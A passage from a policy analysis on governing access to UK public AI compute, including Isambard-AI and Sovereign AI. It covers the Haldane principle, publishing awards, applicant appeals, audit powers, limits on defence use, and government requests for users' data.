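| Separation of civil and military work | A ceiling on classified material | A published limit on defence use |
| Limits on sharing users' data | Data protection law and contract terms | A log of government requests, open to an outside reviewer |

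The arm's-length allocator has the firmest legal basis. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers who fund or direct UKRI to have regard to the Haldane principle, which holds that decisions on individual research proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. This duty makes it harder for a minister to favour a friend's laboratory. It does not stop ministers from choosing research subjects or cover Sovereign AI, which is outside UKRI.

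Publishing awards would probably bring the most benefit for the least effort, since UKRI already has the data. Subsidy law generally requires public bodies to list subsidies above £100,000 in a public database. A complete list of awards would show whether Sovereign AI's companies were crowding out universities, or whether firms with well-connected investors did unusually well. Some defence projects would need vague descriptions, but their hours could still count towards a published total.

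A score for each criterion and two sentences on the main weakness would be enough for an applicant to spot an obvious mistake. An appeal over a three-month award would be useful only if someone outside the programme decided it within a couple of weeks. Appeals could reasonably be limited to complaints about bias or broken rules, since otherwise rejected applicants could appeal just to get a second opinion.

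The audit powers in Isambard-AI's grant terms mostly concern money. The funder may inspect records to verify that the university spent the grant properly, and the university must have policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. An auditor could confirm that the grant was spent properly without examining why one company received a million hours of computing time. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, could examine the allocations as part of a value-for-money study.

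Civil and military work are hard to separate when the same model can guide a delivery robot or a drone. Giving the armed forces their own machine would separate the two clearly, but it would also move military work away from university staff and into secrecy. A published ceiling on defence use of the shared machine may be better, provided that use by dual-use companies counts towards it when a defence body is paying them.

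The data an operator holds need protection from the government as well as from hackers. Bristol's terms allow users' material to be handed to public authorities, which is proper for a criminal investigation. But a minister's office that is merely curious about a critic's research should have to make its request in writing, cite a legal power and accept that an independent reviewer will later read the request. The university could adopt that rule for its own staff without waiting for the government.
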